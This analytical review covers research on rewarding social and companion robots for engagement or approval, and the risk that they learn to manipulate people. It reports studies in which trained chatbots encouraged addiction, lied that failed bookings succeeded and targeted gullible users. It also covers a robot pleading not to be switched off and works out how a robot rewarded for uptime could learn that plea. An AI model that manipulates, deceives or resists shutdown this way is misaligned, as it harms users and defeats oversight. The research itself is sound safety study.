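Lindsey is a mobile robot that guides visitors around the archaeology gallery of The Collection, a museum in Lincoln. Visitors use its touch screen to pick one of four tours, each with five or six exhibits, and can leave whenever they like. In 103 days of operation in 2019, Lindsey gave more than 2,300 tours, but visitors completed only about 18% of them. In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) set out to improve on this by using visitors' engagement as the robot's reward.

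The reward came from a model that Del Duchetto and colleagues had built in the 2020 study. Three people who knew the robot watched videos from its head camera and turned a dial to show how engaged the visitors looked. They covered almost six hours of footage. The correlation between their ratings averaged 0.56 when the researchers smoothed the ratings over one second, and 0.72 over 26 seconds. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from one second of video at a time, with a single score between 0 and 1 for everyone in view together.

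On videos not used in training, the network's mean squared error was 0.126, or a typical error of about 0.35 on that scale. The researchers also tested it on recordings of another robot. Given one moment when people were interacting with that robot and one when they were not, the network scored the first higher 88% of the time. It distinguished interaction from its absence fairly well but measured how absorbed people were much less precisely.

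During a tour, Lindsey averaged this score over each action, such as driving to an exhibit or describing it, and classified the result as low, medium or high. The reward for the action was a random number from the matching third of the scale. Averaging over a whole action would have smoothed out some of the network's errors. The robot could choose the order of the exhibits and decide whether to add a longer explanation at each one.

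For every situation and action, the learning algorithm estimated the total reward over the rest of the tour. It then added a bonus for actions the robot had rarely tried:

bonus = √(1/N + L/(20N))

Here N is the number of times the robot has taken that action in that situation, and L is the number of steps left. With ten steps left, an action tried once has a bonus of about 1.22, which is more than any single reward. After a hundred tries the bonus is about 0.12. The robot therefore experiments when it knows little and later relies on what has worked.

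Del Duchetto and Hanheide started the algorithm with records of thousands of tours under the old fixed policy, so the large bonuses went to new choices. Their version favoured rarely tried actions over untried ones, so the robot, Lindsey, would repeat one unfamiliar choice over several tours before starting on another. The researchers found this useful because it kept Lindsey's behaviour consistent.

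The learning phase began in December 2021, after a long interruption for Covid, and lasted eight weeks. Visitors stopped at 22.8% more exhibits per tour than under the fixed policy, and they completed about 30% more of the tours. If the completion rate started at its 2019 level of 18%, it rose to roughly 23%, so most visitors still left early.

The researchers then ran the fixed policy again for two weeks, and the figures returned to about their old levels. If visitors had lingered only because they were glad to be out after lockdown, they would have done so under either policy. The reversal is therefore good evidence that the robot's new behaviour lengthened the tours, though two weeks is a short comparison. Lindsey improved after exploring only about 13% of the possible combinations of situation and action (the state-action space). Del Duchetto and Hanheide expect further exploration to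 hold visitors even longer.

### What the longer tours were worth

Every action earned Lindsey a positive reward, even with bored visitors, and the researchers acknowledge that this favoured longer tours. A tour consists of an introduction and at least two actions per exhibit, driving there and describing it. Leaving aside the closing action, a tour with a highly engaged visitor who leaves after two exhibits earns 5 × 5/6, or about 4.2 points, while a tour of all five exhibits with medium engagement earns 11 × 1/2, or 5.5. The robot could therefore score higher by giving a longer tour, even if visitors were less engaged. Rewarding the average engagement per action would give the shorter tour the higher score, but then the robot could gain by ending a tour as soon as interest dipped.

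The longer explanations also earned extra reward, because each one counted as another action. Under the fixed policy, the robot described an exhibit and let visitors choose whether to hear more. In the learning phase, it made that choice for them. It gave the extra explanation more often at the beginning of the tour, and later only when engagement was medium or high, much as a good human guide might. But a visitor who asks for more detail gives clear evidence of interest, and Lindsey replaced that explicit feedback with an estimate from its camera.

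Meanwhile, the engagement that the camera detected was lower in the learning phase than in the fixed-policy periods before and after it. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks may have made visitors harder for the model to read. The timing fits, since England's legal requirement to wear masks in many indoor public places ended in late January 2022, shortly before the robot went back to its fixed policy. The longer tours could also explain the drop. If half-interested visitors stay when they would previously have left, average engagement falls while total reward rises, as in the five-exhibit tour above. The results don't separate the two explanations.

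The study reports no measure of benefit to visitors, such as what they learned or whether they enjoyed the tour. By the formula n × b, a 22.8% increase in exhibits left visitors better off unless the average value of an exhibit fell by more than about 19%. A fall that large seems unlikely because visitors could walk away at any moment. But the formula omits the value of what they would otherwise have done with the time, such as exploring the gallery by themselves.

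Lindsey also had little opportunity to learn to influence people the way the simulated recommenders did. Its algorithm treated each tour as a separate episode, so nothing a visitor did after leaving could affect the reward for that tour. A home robot interacts with the same people every day, so it would have an incentive to influence them this way if its designers counted reward across days.

### A tutor rewarded for learning as well

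Where a designer can measure the benefit, engagement need not carry the whole reward. Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, built such a reward for Tega, a small robot that tells stories to children. The children were aged four to six, attended schools in the Boston area, and were bilingual or still learning English. Tega told a picture-book story, asked questions along the way and then invited the child to retell it. For each child, it learned how difficult the words and grammar should be and chose the next book from a library of 81. Its reward was:

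reward = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

Each part ran from −100 to 100. The engagement part rose as the child's face became more animated relative to that child's usual range, and it was negative whenever the child didn't answer a question. The learning part depended on which phrases from the story the child reused when retelling it. It gave the most credit for an unfamiliar word in a sentence whose grammar was at or above the child's level.

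Suppose a story thrills a girl, and her face is at its most animated when she answers the question, for an engagement score of 100. She reuses nothing from the story, so the reward is 50 − 50 = 0. A second story interests her moderately, for an engagement score of 50, but she reuses a difficult new phrase, so the reward is 25 + 50 = 75. On engagement alone, the thrilling story would score higher, 100 to 50. *Robofriend* (2023) describes a storytelling teddy bear whose reward is based on engagement alone. The bear's main objective is to keep a small group of children attentive, and its reward comes from camera images of them.

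Park's team added engagement to the reward because they feared that a robot rewarded only for new language would always pick the hardest book. This is a more modest use of engagement than Lindsey's, and it fits the therapists' argument better, because learning remains the aim and keeping the child's interest only limits how the robot may pursue it.

The researchers compared three groups, 67 children in all, over three months. One group had the personalized robot, another had a robot with a fixed sequence of books, and the third had no robot. The stories contained 25 rare words, and the children later matched each word to one of four pictures, so guessing would get about 25% right. Children with the personalized robot got 49% right, those with the fixed sequence 39%, and those without a robot 25%. The personalized group also leaned forward more often and had higher electrodermal activity,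 a measure of arousal taken from the skin, which the researchers interpret as greater engagement.

Engagement and learning therefore rose together, as the defenders of engagement would predict. But no robot was rewarded for engagement alone or for learning alone, so the experiment can't show what the engagement part of the reward contributed. The policies also hadn't settled after eight sessions, by which point each of the 120 combinations of situation and action had come up fewer than four times on average. Some of the advantage may have come from the personalized robot's updated record of the words each child knew, which also guided its choice of books.

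Another reason for caution about rewarding an animated face comes from a related study of children's facial expressions and vocabulary learning with a robot. Its abstract, listed beside *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* in the US National Science Foundation's repository, reports that several emotional states went with better learning at some moments and worse learning at others, such as after a wrong answer. A reward that always favours excitement would therefore sometimes encourage it when it goes with worse learning.

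### Newer evidence from a shopping mall and from homes

Park's robot had only one reward function, so its results can't show how much the choice of reward matters. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What you reward is what you learn* with Sota, a 28-centimetre robot that gives directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, Sota learned which of six combinations of speaking speed and level of detail to use. The researchers ran the same learning method with three rewards, using about 480 encounters for each.

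The method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each way of speaking. Before each conversation, it draws one value at random from each range and uses the way of speaking with the highest value. Rarely tried options have wide ranges, so they still get chosen sometimes. The method doesn't plan beyond the current conversation. Users entered the ratings for the first reward on a tablet. For the other two rewards, three of the researchers watched by video and voted on whether the conversation had succeeded.

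| What counted as success | Way of speaking used most | Highest success rate | Result for fast, detailed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| User rating of 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal speed, detailed (50.0% of encounters) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) | Third of the six |
| A thank-you or goodbye at the end | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) | 0 successes in 8 |
| At least two exchanges | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) | 70 successes in 117 |

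Fast, detailed speech was the most successful way to prolong a conversation, but it never led to a polite ending in eight attempts. That is a small sample, though a true success rate of 39% would produce eight straight failures only about 2% of the time. People may have kept talking because they had not followed the answer, but the study can't confirm this. The three rewards also ran at different times and on two floors, so the robot met somewhat different crowds. Even so, the experiment supports the paper's title. A designer who counts exchanges, a common measure of engagement, may get a different robot from one who asks people for a rating. None of the three rewards measured whether people found the shop they were looking for.

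A home experiment with a commercial robot raises a harder problem for the therapeutic case. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, recruited 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already used a companion robot called Qrobot. They randomly assigned families to keep the robot for eight weeks or give it up. The children who kept it became less anxious, and families found it easy to use. But the children who gave it up improved more in social motivation, in understanding emotions, and in empathy toward caregivers and other children.

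Meng and colleagues accept that a robot must engage a child in order to help, but they deny that engagement shows the child is getting better at dealing with people. They argue that the predictability of a robot, which makes it calming, may also reduce the child's incentive to practise with less predictable humans. A reward for engagement would count every hour with Qrobot as a success and could not measure what the other children gained without the robot.

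The trial was small, and the researchers kept no log of how the children spent their time. Parents may have replaced the robot with shared activities, in which case the improvement came as much from them as from the robot's absence. But the omission is the same as in the museum calculation, and the stakes are higher. Time spent with a robot could be used in other ways, some of which may be worth more to a child learning to deal with people.

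Designers can sometimes reduce the conflict between engagement and learning. *ELLA* (2026), a study of a robot that teaches language at home through generated stories, found that repetition helped children learn words while novelty kept them interested. It suggests repeating the target words in new stories. A robot rewarded only for attention would tell new stories, but nothing in its reward would make it repeat the words.

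*Signal or 'Noise'* offers two remedies for robots that people stop using. One is small talk, which could build rapport and lead users to see the robot as part of their own group, a bias that softens their reaction to its errors. The other is to provide a service that people would want whether or not a robot performed it. Only the second requires the robot to be useful, but because both might bring people back, a learning system rewarded for repeat visits would not distinguish between them.

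## The view that a single home gives a robot too little data to learn manipulation

A robot rewarded for repeat visits has to learn what brings people back, but in a single household it gets feedback from only a few people, and more slowly than a recommender does. If it learns only from them, it may never gather enough evidence to over-optimize a proxy such as approval.

No researcher seems to have defended this argument in full. Its parts come from the statistics of online experiments, attempts to train systems on delayed rewards, and the fact that robots are slow. Together they make a good case that a robot that starts out knowing nothing about people would get too little data from one home to learn to manipulate them.

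### How many reactions a comparison takes

Suppose a companion robot can answer its owner plainly or flatter her a little, and each time she either approves or doesn't. To learn that flattery pays, the robot has to compare two approval rates, and chance blurs both. Companies that run A/B tests have the same problem. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule for how many observations each version needs:

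n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the versions and σ is the standard deviation of a single observation. The 16 comes from rounding up 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 holds the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a yes-or-no reaction with an average approval rate p, σ² is p(1 − p). Writing d for the difference in approval gives:

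trials of each behaviour ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

The table assumes that the owner approves about half the time and that the robot gets 20 reactions a day, which is a guess at what a talkative family might produce.

| Difference in approval | Trials of each behaviour | Trials in all | Days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| 10 points | 400 | 800 | 40 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 3,200 | 160 |
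| 2 points | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The number of observations required grows with the inverse square of the effect, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) also points out. Scarce data therefore keeps a robot from learning subtle tactics but not strong ones. A tactic that adds two points of approval takes almost three years to confirm, while one that adds ten takes less than six weeks.

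That is somewhat reassuring, because a family is more likely to notice a strong tactic, such as a robot that acts upset whenever someone leaves the room. A robot in one home would also struggle to detect a gain as small as the one Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender got from polarizing its users.

Real reactions can be much rarer than 20 a day. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot to earn more heart emojis, which users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. Their most aggressively trained version raised that rate by 28%. By the formula, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% takes about 230,000 messages per version, and Meta gave each version at least a million prompts. A household exchanging 20 messages a day with its robot would need more than 60 years to compare two versions.

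### What the formula leaves out

The calculation overstates the difficulty of learning in one respect, because a robot can act on a difference before it is statistically established. Suppose the robot tries each behaviour 400 times over 40 days and then adopts whichever earned more approval. If flattery's true approval rate is two percentage points higher, the robot will choose flattery about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the gap is ten points, it will do so more than 99% of the time. A robot that learns this way can therefore drift toward a subtle tactic years before there is enough data to confirm that the tactic earns more approval.

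Most of the other simplifications make learning look easier than it is. The formula treats reactions as independent, but in a home one bad morning can make a person's reactions worse all day. If the robot chooses its behaviour afresh for every reply, bad mornings affect both behaviours about equally and distort the comparison little. If it keeps one manner all day, as a companion with a stable character would, it may get closer to one independent observation a day than 20. Zhou and colleagues at Apple found a similar problem with people who visit a site repeatedly. The standard formula indicated that one experiment needed a week, but it needed four weeks once they accounted for the correlation between a person's visits.

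A robot also has more than two things it could say. Testing ten ways of speaking, with 10,000 trials of each, would take almost 14 years.

By then the owner would have changed. Even 1,000 days is long enough for a toddler to start school or for a retired man to lose his hearing, and reactions from before the change may mislead the robot. If only the last 60 days of feedback still describe the owner, the robot has 1,200 useful reactions at any time. Solving the formula for the smallest difference the robot can reliably detect gives √(8 / 1,200), or about eight percentage points, however long it stays in the home.

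### Rewards that arrive months late

To learn a tactic whose reward comes late, such as fostering dependence in the cooking example, a robot must identify which of its past actions led to today's approval. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

Suppose a flattering reply adds 0.1 approvals on average, but at some unknown moment in the next 90 days. The robot could credit each reply with all the approval that follows it in that period. At 20 reactions a day, that total covers 1,800 reactions and has 1,800 times the variance of a single one, so the robot would need 720,000 trials of each behaviour instead of 400. A lasting effect would be easier to detect because it adds to many later reactions, but the noise would be just as large.

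Q-learning and related methods reduce this noise by passing credit back one step at a time. They work well only if the robot's record of each moment includes how far the owner has already changed, but growing dependence on the robot is hard to observe.

Alternating between the two tactics doesn't solve the problem either, because a habit the owner forms on days when the robot cooks will also affect her ratings on days when it teaches. For a clean comparison, the robot would need several similar owners, or one who changed back after each trial. If a tactic works by permanently changing the owner, a single home allows roughly one trial of it.

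Engineers with far more data also have trouble learning from delayed signals. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, can be much harder to model than emoji reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users. In exploratory runs, they counted those reactions over as many as ten steps, but training was so unstable that these runs produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour over runs that counted one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long horizons improve.

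A designer can also avoid the delay without building a robot that plans far ahead. Meta chose heart emojis partly because they correlate with later use of the chatbot. When the share of hearts among a user's first-day messages was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. A robot rewarded for a similar sign could pursue long-term attachment using only immediate reactions, since the company would already have found the link in other people's data. But the correlation doesn't show that hearts make people stay, so a robot trained to get hearts may get them without making anyone more attached.

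### The price of a trial

A user can scroll past a bad recommendation in a moment, but a robot's mistake takes minutes and can break a glass or frighten a child. At the three minutes per towel that Figure allowed, 20,000 trials would take 1,000 hours. An owner may also switch off a robot that behaves oddly every other time, which ends the feedback.

Makers therefore have good reason to limit experiments in the home to small variations on behaviour they already trust. These tend to produce small differences in approval, which take the longest to detect. For physical work, this may be the strongest part of the argument that a single home provides too little data.

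Conversation is much easier to experiment with than manipulation, because a companion robot can change a phrase in seconds without breaking anything. A robot also doesn't have to try everything, since the museum guide robot Lindsey kept visitors for longer after exploring only a fraction of its options.

### Models that arrive knowing how people respond

The case so far depends on a robot that starts with no knowledge of how to manipulate people, but a robot that talks through a large language model already has some. The model's training text is full of people responding to praise, guilt and reassurance. Because flattery is already in its repertoire, the robot needs only enough evidence to tell whether it works on this owner.

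Recommenders have long faced a version of this problem, known as cold start, when a new user signs up. Huang and colleagues list remedies that a robot could also use. It could begin with the preferences of similar people, transfer what a model learned elsewhere, have a language model reason about what the owner would probably like, or interview her. It could then run experiments and use the feedback to refine its guess.

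A method from 2026 shows how much a pretrained model can get from a single reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take a model's answer and the user's next message. They run the same model again with that message added to its prompt, and compare how probable each word of the original answer is with and without it:

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier words) ]

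Here yᵢ is the i-th word of the answer (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), x is the conversation up to that point, o is the user's next message and π is the probability under the model. Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. If the user asks for a more formal email, "Hey" gets a strongly negative A. One message from the user gives the model a separate signal for each word of the answer.

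The researchers tested the method on a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, or two and a half days at 20 exchanges a day, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons. After 200 exchanges, or ten days, they won more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted, so changes in an owner's preferences may be less of an obstacle than the 60-day calculation suggests. However, the language model that played the user also judged the summaries.

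These results are consistent with the sample-size formula, because detecting a 35-point gap between two known styles takes only about 60 trials. With pretraining, the model didn't have to search for the right style among many others.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar speeds for a computer assistant with three simulated users: a student who wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The assistant counted as adapted once its first answer suited the user in three sessions running. With a separate model for each user, this took an average of 15 sessions, compared with 21 when training used only a score for each answer. Two systems that only store notes in memory also needed about 15, so a robot might adapt to a household just as fast without any training in the home.

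The delay also seems to be short with real people. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025) reports a pilot study in which personalization became noticeable only after several interactions, which is still far less than 1,000 days.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would learn to manipulate anyone. The models learned to satisfy simple tastes that the users were willing to reveal. Kleine Buening and colleagues do warn that their method can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and that users could steer a model toward manipulative behaviour over time.

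### Learning to target the susceptible few

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested manipulation directly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their scenarios. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. In one scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or violence. In another, they asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error. In a third, they wanted advice on whether to try something risky, and in a fourth, they asked about politics.

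After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as if users had given a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if users had given a thumbs-down. They trained the model on those labels and used the updated version in the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged addictions and theft, and the booking assistant told customers that failed bookings had gone through.

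In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by dividing users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to answers that endorsed their worst impulses. The others preferred honest help. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in that group and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In a variant with equal numbers of each, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red.

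Each round of this experiment drew on thousands of conversations with different simulated users. One household, at 20 conversations a day, would take months to supply that many. The result shows how a model could learn manipulation before it reaches a home. Once there, it would only have to recognize what kind of person its owner is, which might take only a few minutes of conversation.

Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if companies train a separate model for each user, though they didn't test this. Under the scarcity argument, the problem should ease. A personal model could fit its owner more closely, but if it trained only on her data, it would lack the thousands of other reactions the chatbot learned from. A model that first learns from many people and then adapts to one is the likelier danger.

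In the experiment, mixing in safety examples barely helped, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and one that had learned to target the 2%.

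The researchers invented the users' weaknesses, and they concede that parts of the setup were unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works. They argue that the result depends on only a small minority of real people rewarding bad advice. That is plausible, though the experiment can't show how large the minority is. The models were also weak by today's standards, but the behaviour emerged in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 as well as in Llama.

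The Meta study by Han and colleagues has since supplied evidence from real users. They trained a second model on a million examples to predict which answers would earn a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Giving hearts more weight produced a more bubbly chatbot with lower helpfulness scores. When the researchers gave hearts too much weight, it began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is a mild case of proxy over-optimization with real people, and the study doesn't show that it changed what anyone wanted. Learning to earn hearts took a million examples, but a robot that came with the finished model would need none of its own.

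### When a robot misreads its owner

A robot with little data can also harm its owner by misjudging what she prefers. Suppose she approves of plain answers ten percentage points more often than flattery. After two days, with 20 trials of each, a robot that adopts whichever got more approval has about a one in four chance of choosing flattery. If it then stops trying plain answers, it will never discover the mistake. This harm involves no manipulation, and the robot gains no extra approval from it.

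A system that misreads a user can apply a harmful skill it learned elsewhere. In another variant of the therapy scenario, Williams's team gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the chatbot had to infer which kind it was talking to from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the other users, who would have rated honest help more highly.

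Whether such a gamble pays depends on how common gameable users are. If q is the probability that the owner is gameable, encouraging a bad habit raises the expected reward when

q × gain > (1 − q) × loss,

where the gain is the extra reward from a gameable owner and the loss is the reward forfeited with anyone else. If the two are equal, the balance tips at q = 0.5. Half the users in this variant were gameable, so a slight hint in the conversation could tip it. Where such people are rare, the chatbot would need much stronger evidence, and Williams and colleagues expect the two percentages to change accordingly.

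An owner who dislikes being encouraged to gamble will probably say so, and the robot needs few repetitions to learn from a reaction that strong. A gameable owner won't object, because she likes what she hears. More feedback from the same home would therefore correct many of the robot's misreadings, but it would also give a robot rewarded for approval better evidence of which tactics work on its owner.

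## The view that a physical companion influences people more than a feed does

The better a manipulative tactic works, the faster a robot could learn it. By the sample-size formula, a robot whose flattery moves its owner twice as much as a chatbot's would need only a quarter as many trials to detect the effect. Some researchers believe that robots do influence people more, because people respond to a machine in the room partly as they would to another person. If so, home robots may be a more serious case than recommenders, even though each robot learns from fewer people.

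### From a robot's body to its owner's preferences

Franklin and Ashton (2022) make this argument in a short position paper, *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*. They begin with embodiment, meaning that the robot has a physical body in the same space as its user. They argue that a body triggers the social responses people normally have to one another. For example, people rate physical robots as more watchful and enjoyable than computers, and they empathize more with a physical robot that seems to be in pain than with a virtual one. The body also carries sensors, which help the robot guess what its user feels and intends.

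Franklin and Ashton claim that these responses give robots more power over behaviour than other technologies have. They cite studies in which people followed a robot's instructions more readily than a tablet's, and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots.

The last step in the argument is that an adaptive robot, by changing what its owner does, will also change what she wants, because people often start doing something before they like it. A man who walks every evening because his robot suggests it may come to like walking. Franklin and Ashton add that a robot could exploit this by making people more predictable, as Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender did.

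On this last step, the paper first says that behaviour "can" lead to new preferences, but it concludes that any change in behaviour that a robot causes will create them. The stronger claim can't be right, because someone who lifts her feet for a robot vacuum cleaner does not come to prefer lifting them. The weaker claim is plausible, and the paper supports it with a single reference, to Ariely and Norton's 2008 article *How actions create – not just reveal – preferences*. The paper reports no data of its own, so its case depends on the studies it cites.

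### The same request from a robot and from a screen

The tablet comparison comes from *People respond better to robots than computer tablets delivering healthcare instructions* (Mann, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015). Either a robot or a tablet asked 65 members of the public about their health, gave them simple physical tests and led them through a relaxation exercise. People with the robot talked and smiled more, and were more likely to do the exercise. They also rated the robot higher for trust, enjoyment and wanting to use it again. Franklin and Ashton say that people followed the robot's instructions because they wanted to interact with it, but something else, such as the novelty of meeting a robot, may explain both.

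*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* describes an experiment in which participants moved books for a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases. But when it asked them to do something odd, such as throw books into the trash, they complied more often if it was in the room, according to Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*.

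Deng's team reviewed 65 studies from 2003 to 2017, most of them controlled laboratory experiments. Of the experiments, 57 measured what people thought of the machine. The physical robot did better in 43, the virtual or bodiless version did better in 7, and 7 found no clear difference. On task performance, the review lists 37 results in favour of the physical robot, 12 neutral and 3 against, which add up to 52, although the review gives the total as 57. The counts are lopsided enough to suggest a real effect, but they treat small and large effects alike. Task performance also includes measures such as solving a puzzle in fewer moves, which is not the same as complying with a robot's requests.

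*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015), an earlier review of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen. People responded similarly to a robot and a virtual character when both appeared on a screen. The effect therefore seems to come from sharing a room with the machine, and a cartoon robot in a phone app would gain nothing from looking like a robot.

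These experiments hold the request constant and change only whether a robot or a screen delivers it, so they measure what a body adds to a given message. A feed rarely makes requests. It influences people by choosing among millions of items, over thousands of sessions, with a model trained on other users' reactions. A robot could be more persuasive than a tablet reading the same script and still influence its owner less than a feed does.

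Recent work also raises doubts about the advantage of a body. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, and another that found none between a robot and a smart speaker. In the first study, people trusted the robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones, which *Responsible Personalisation* presents as a possible sign of embodied persuasion. Since trust in the two versions did not differ, familiarity could explain the rise just as well. In the second study, however, people were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker after the machine made mistakes. This may matter a lot for home robots that still leave many chores unfinished.

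Andriella's team think that a body and personalization strengthen each other. People find personalized behaviour harder to ignore, and are more inclined to interpret it as caring, when a machine a metre away performs it. The most direct support comes from an experiment by Leyzberg and colleagues, which Andriella's team also cite. Students learned more from a personalized robot tutor in the room than from personalized tutoring by a voice alone or a character on a screen. The robot's advantage helped these students, but a robot with a worse goal could use it too.

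Researchers disagree about whether the advantage extends to persuasion. *Do robots need bodies?* (Hindi, 2026) reports on a paper in *Science Robotics* by researchers at the University of Michigan and Wayne State University, who argue that a body's importance depends on the task. One of them, Lionel Robert, says that physical presence may not matter for verbal cues or persuasive communication, and that researchers do not yet know. If it does not, a body adds least to companion robots that mainly talk, the ones whose influence seems most worrying.

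### Going along with a group of robots

Franklin and Ashton's evidence on groups builds on experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, a question almost everyone answers correctly alone. When a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer first, participants went along with them about a third of the time. Two teams had tried this with groups of robots and found no conformity.

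Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that the line test was too easy and replaced it with a card game that has no obvious right answer. In each round, a participant saw a word, such as "irony", and picked the best match from six whimsical drawings. Three 15-centimetre robots shaped like snowmen chose as well. In six of the 20 rounds, the researchers had all three robots pick the same card, which differed from the participant's. Fifteen people could see the group's choices before giving a final answer, and they switched to the robots' card 29% of the time. Another fifteen could not see those choices and switched 6% of the time. Many participants stopped following the robots after the robots picked a wrong card.

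The experiment shows that people take robots' opinions into account, but not that the robots' bodies mattered, because the two groups also had different information. The choices appeared as red crosses on a shared screen, and three crosses from strangers online might have had the same effect. In a game with no obvious answer, it is reasonable to reconsider when three other players disagree. Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues later ran a similar game with 63 people to separate this kind of conformity from peer pressure, and they report in the subtitle of *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* that robots cause both.

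With the original line test, the result depended on age. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested 60 adults, who judged the lines alone, with three human actors or with three small humanoid robots. The adults were less accurate when the actors gave wrong answers, but the robots had no detectable effect. The researchers also tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. The children did worse when the robots were wrong, and 74% of their mistakes in those rounds matched the robots' answer. Vollmer's team concede that the children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots, but point out that this would still be influence, since someone always owns a robot. A companion robot in a family home may therefore have more influence on the children than on their parents.

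Some of the influence people attribute to a robot's body may come from its voice. Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers found that people conformed significantly more often to an assistant with a human voice than to one that used text. Smart speakers and phones share that advantage with robots.

### A robot that asked to stay on

A robot can influence people by objecting when they try to stop using it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this with 85 people, nearly all of them students, in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot from another room. It kept to the task with some participants, while with others it joked and talked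 about itself, once claiming to have eaten a pizza as big as it was.

A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot pleaded, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who switched it off waited ten seconds on average if it had objected and just under five if it had not. People whose businesslike robot had suddenly begun to plead hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds. Horstmann's team suspect that the emotional outburst clashed with the impression these people had already formed.

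The experimenters wrote the plea, but a learning robot could find a similar tactic if it were rewarded for time spent switched on. If the gap were as large as the one between these two groups, the robot would need about 29 switch-offs with a plea and 29 without to detect the effect, according to the sample-size formula. That would take about two months if its owner turned it off once a night, though by then the pleading might have lost its effect on her.

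The experiment is weaker evidence that robots have a special influence than it first seems. Seventy per cent of the people who heard the plea switched the robot off anyway. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will, but others were curious whether it would go on interacting or worried about doing something wrong. The experiment did not test a version on a screen, so a pleading cartoon on a tablet might have had the same effect. The robot's chatty manner made no significant difference to whether people switched it off.

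### A long relationship with one machine

A companion robot would have years, rather than ten minutes, to build a relationship. Deng and colleagues warn that people can become attached to a robot and feel grief or anxiety when it is taken away. The work they cite dates from 1975, long before companion robots reached homes, so it is more an analogy than a finding about robots. Horstmann's experiment offers a little direct evidence. People liked the chatty robot better than the businesslike one, and those who liked the robot more were more stressed after switching it off.

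Some makers want their robots to seem fond of people. Amazon designed its wheeled home robot, Astro, to resemble a companion pet. *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people*, by Lee, Atrash and colleagues, lists ten principles for how Astro should keep people company. One is that users should understand why the robot has come over to them, and one suggested reason is that it "enjoys being with people". An owner who believes that may find it harder to send the robot away.

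Attachment also affects what the robot learns. An owner who talks to it every evening may mention a quarrel with her sister or her worries about money, and each disclosure makes it easier for the robot to predict what will influence her. Recommenders have to infer such things from clicks. But people don't necessarily disclose more to a robot than to a screen, because someone who feels that a robot is watching her may say less.

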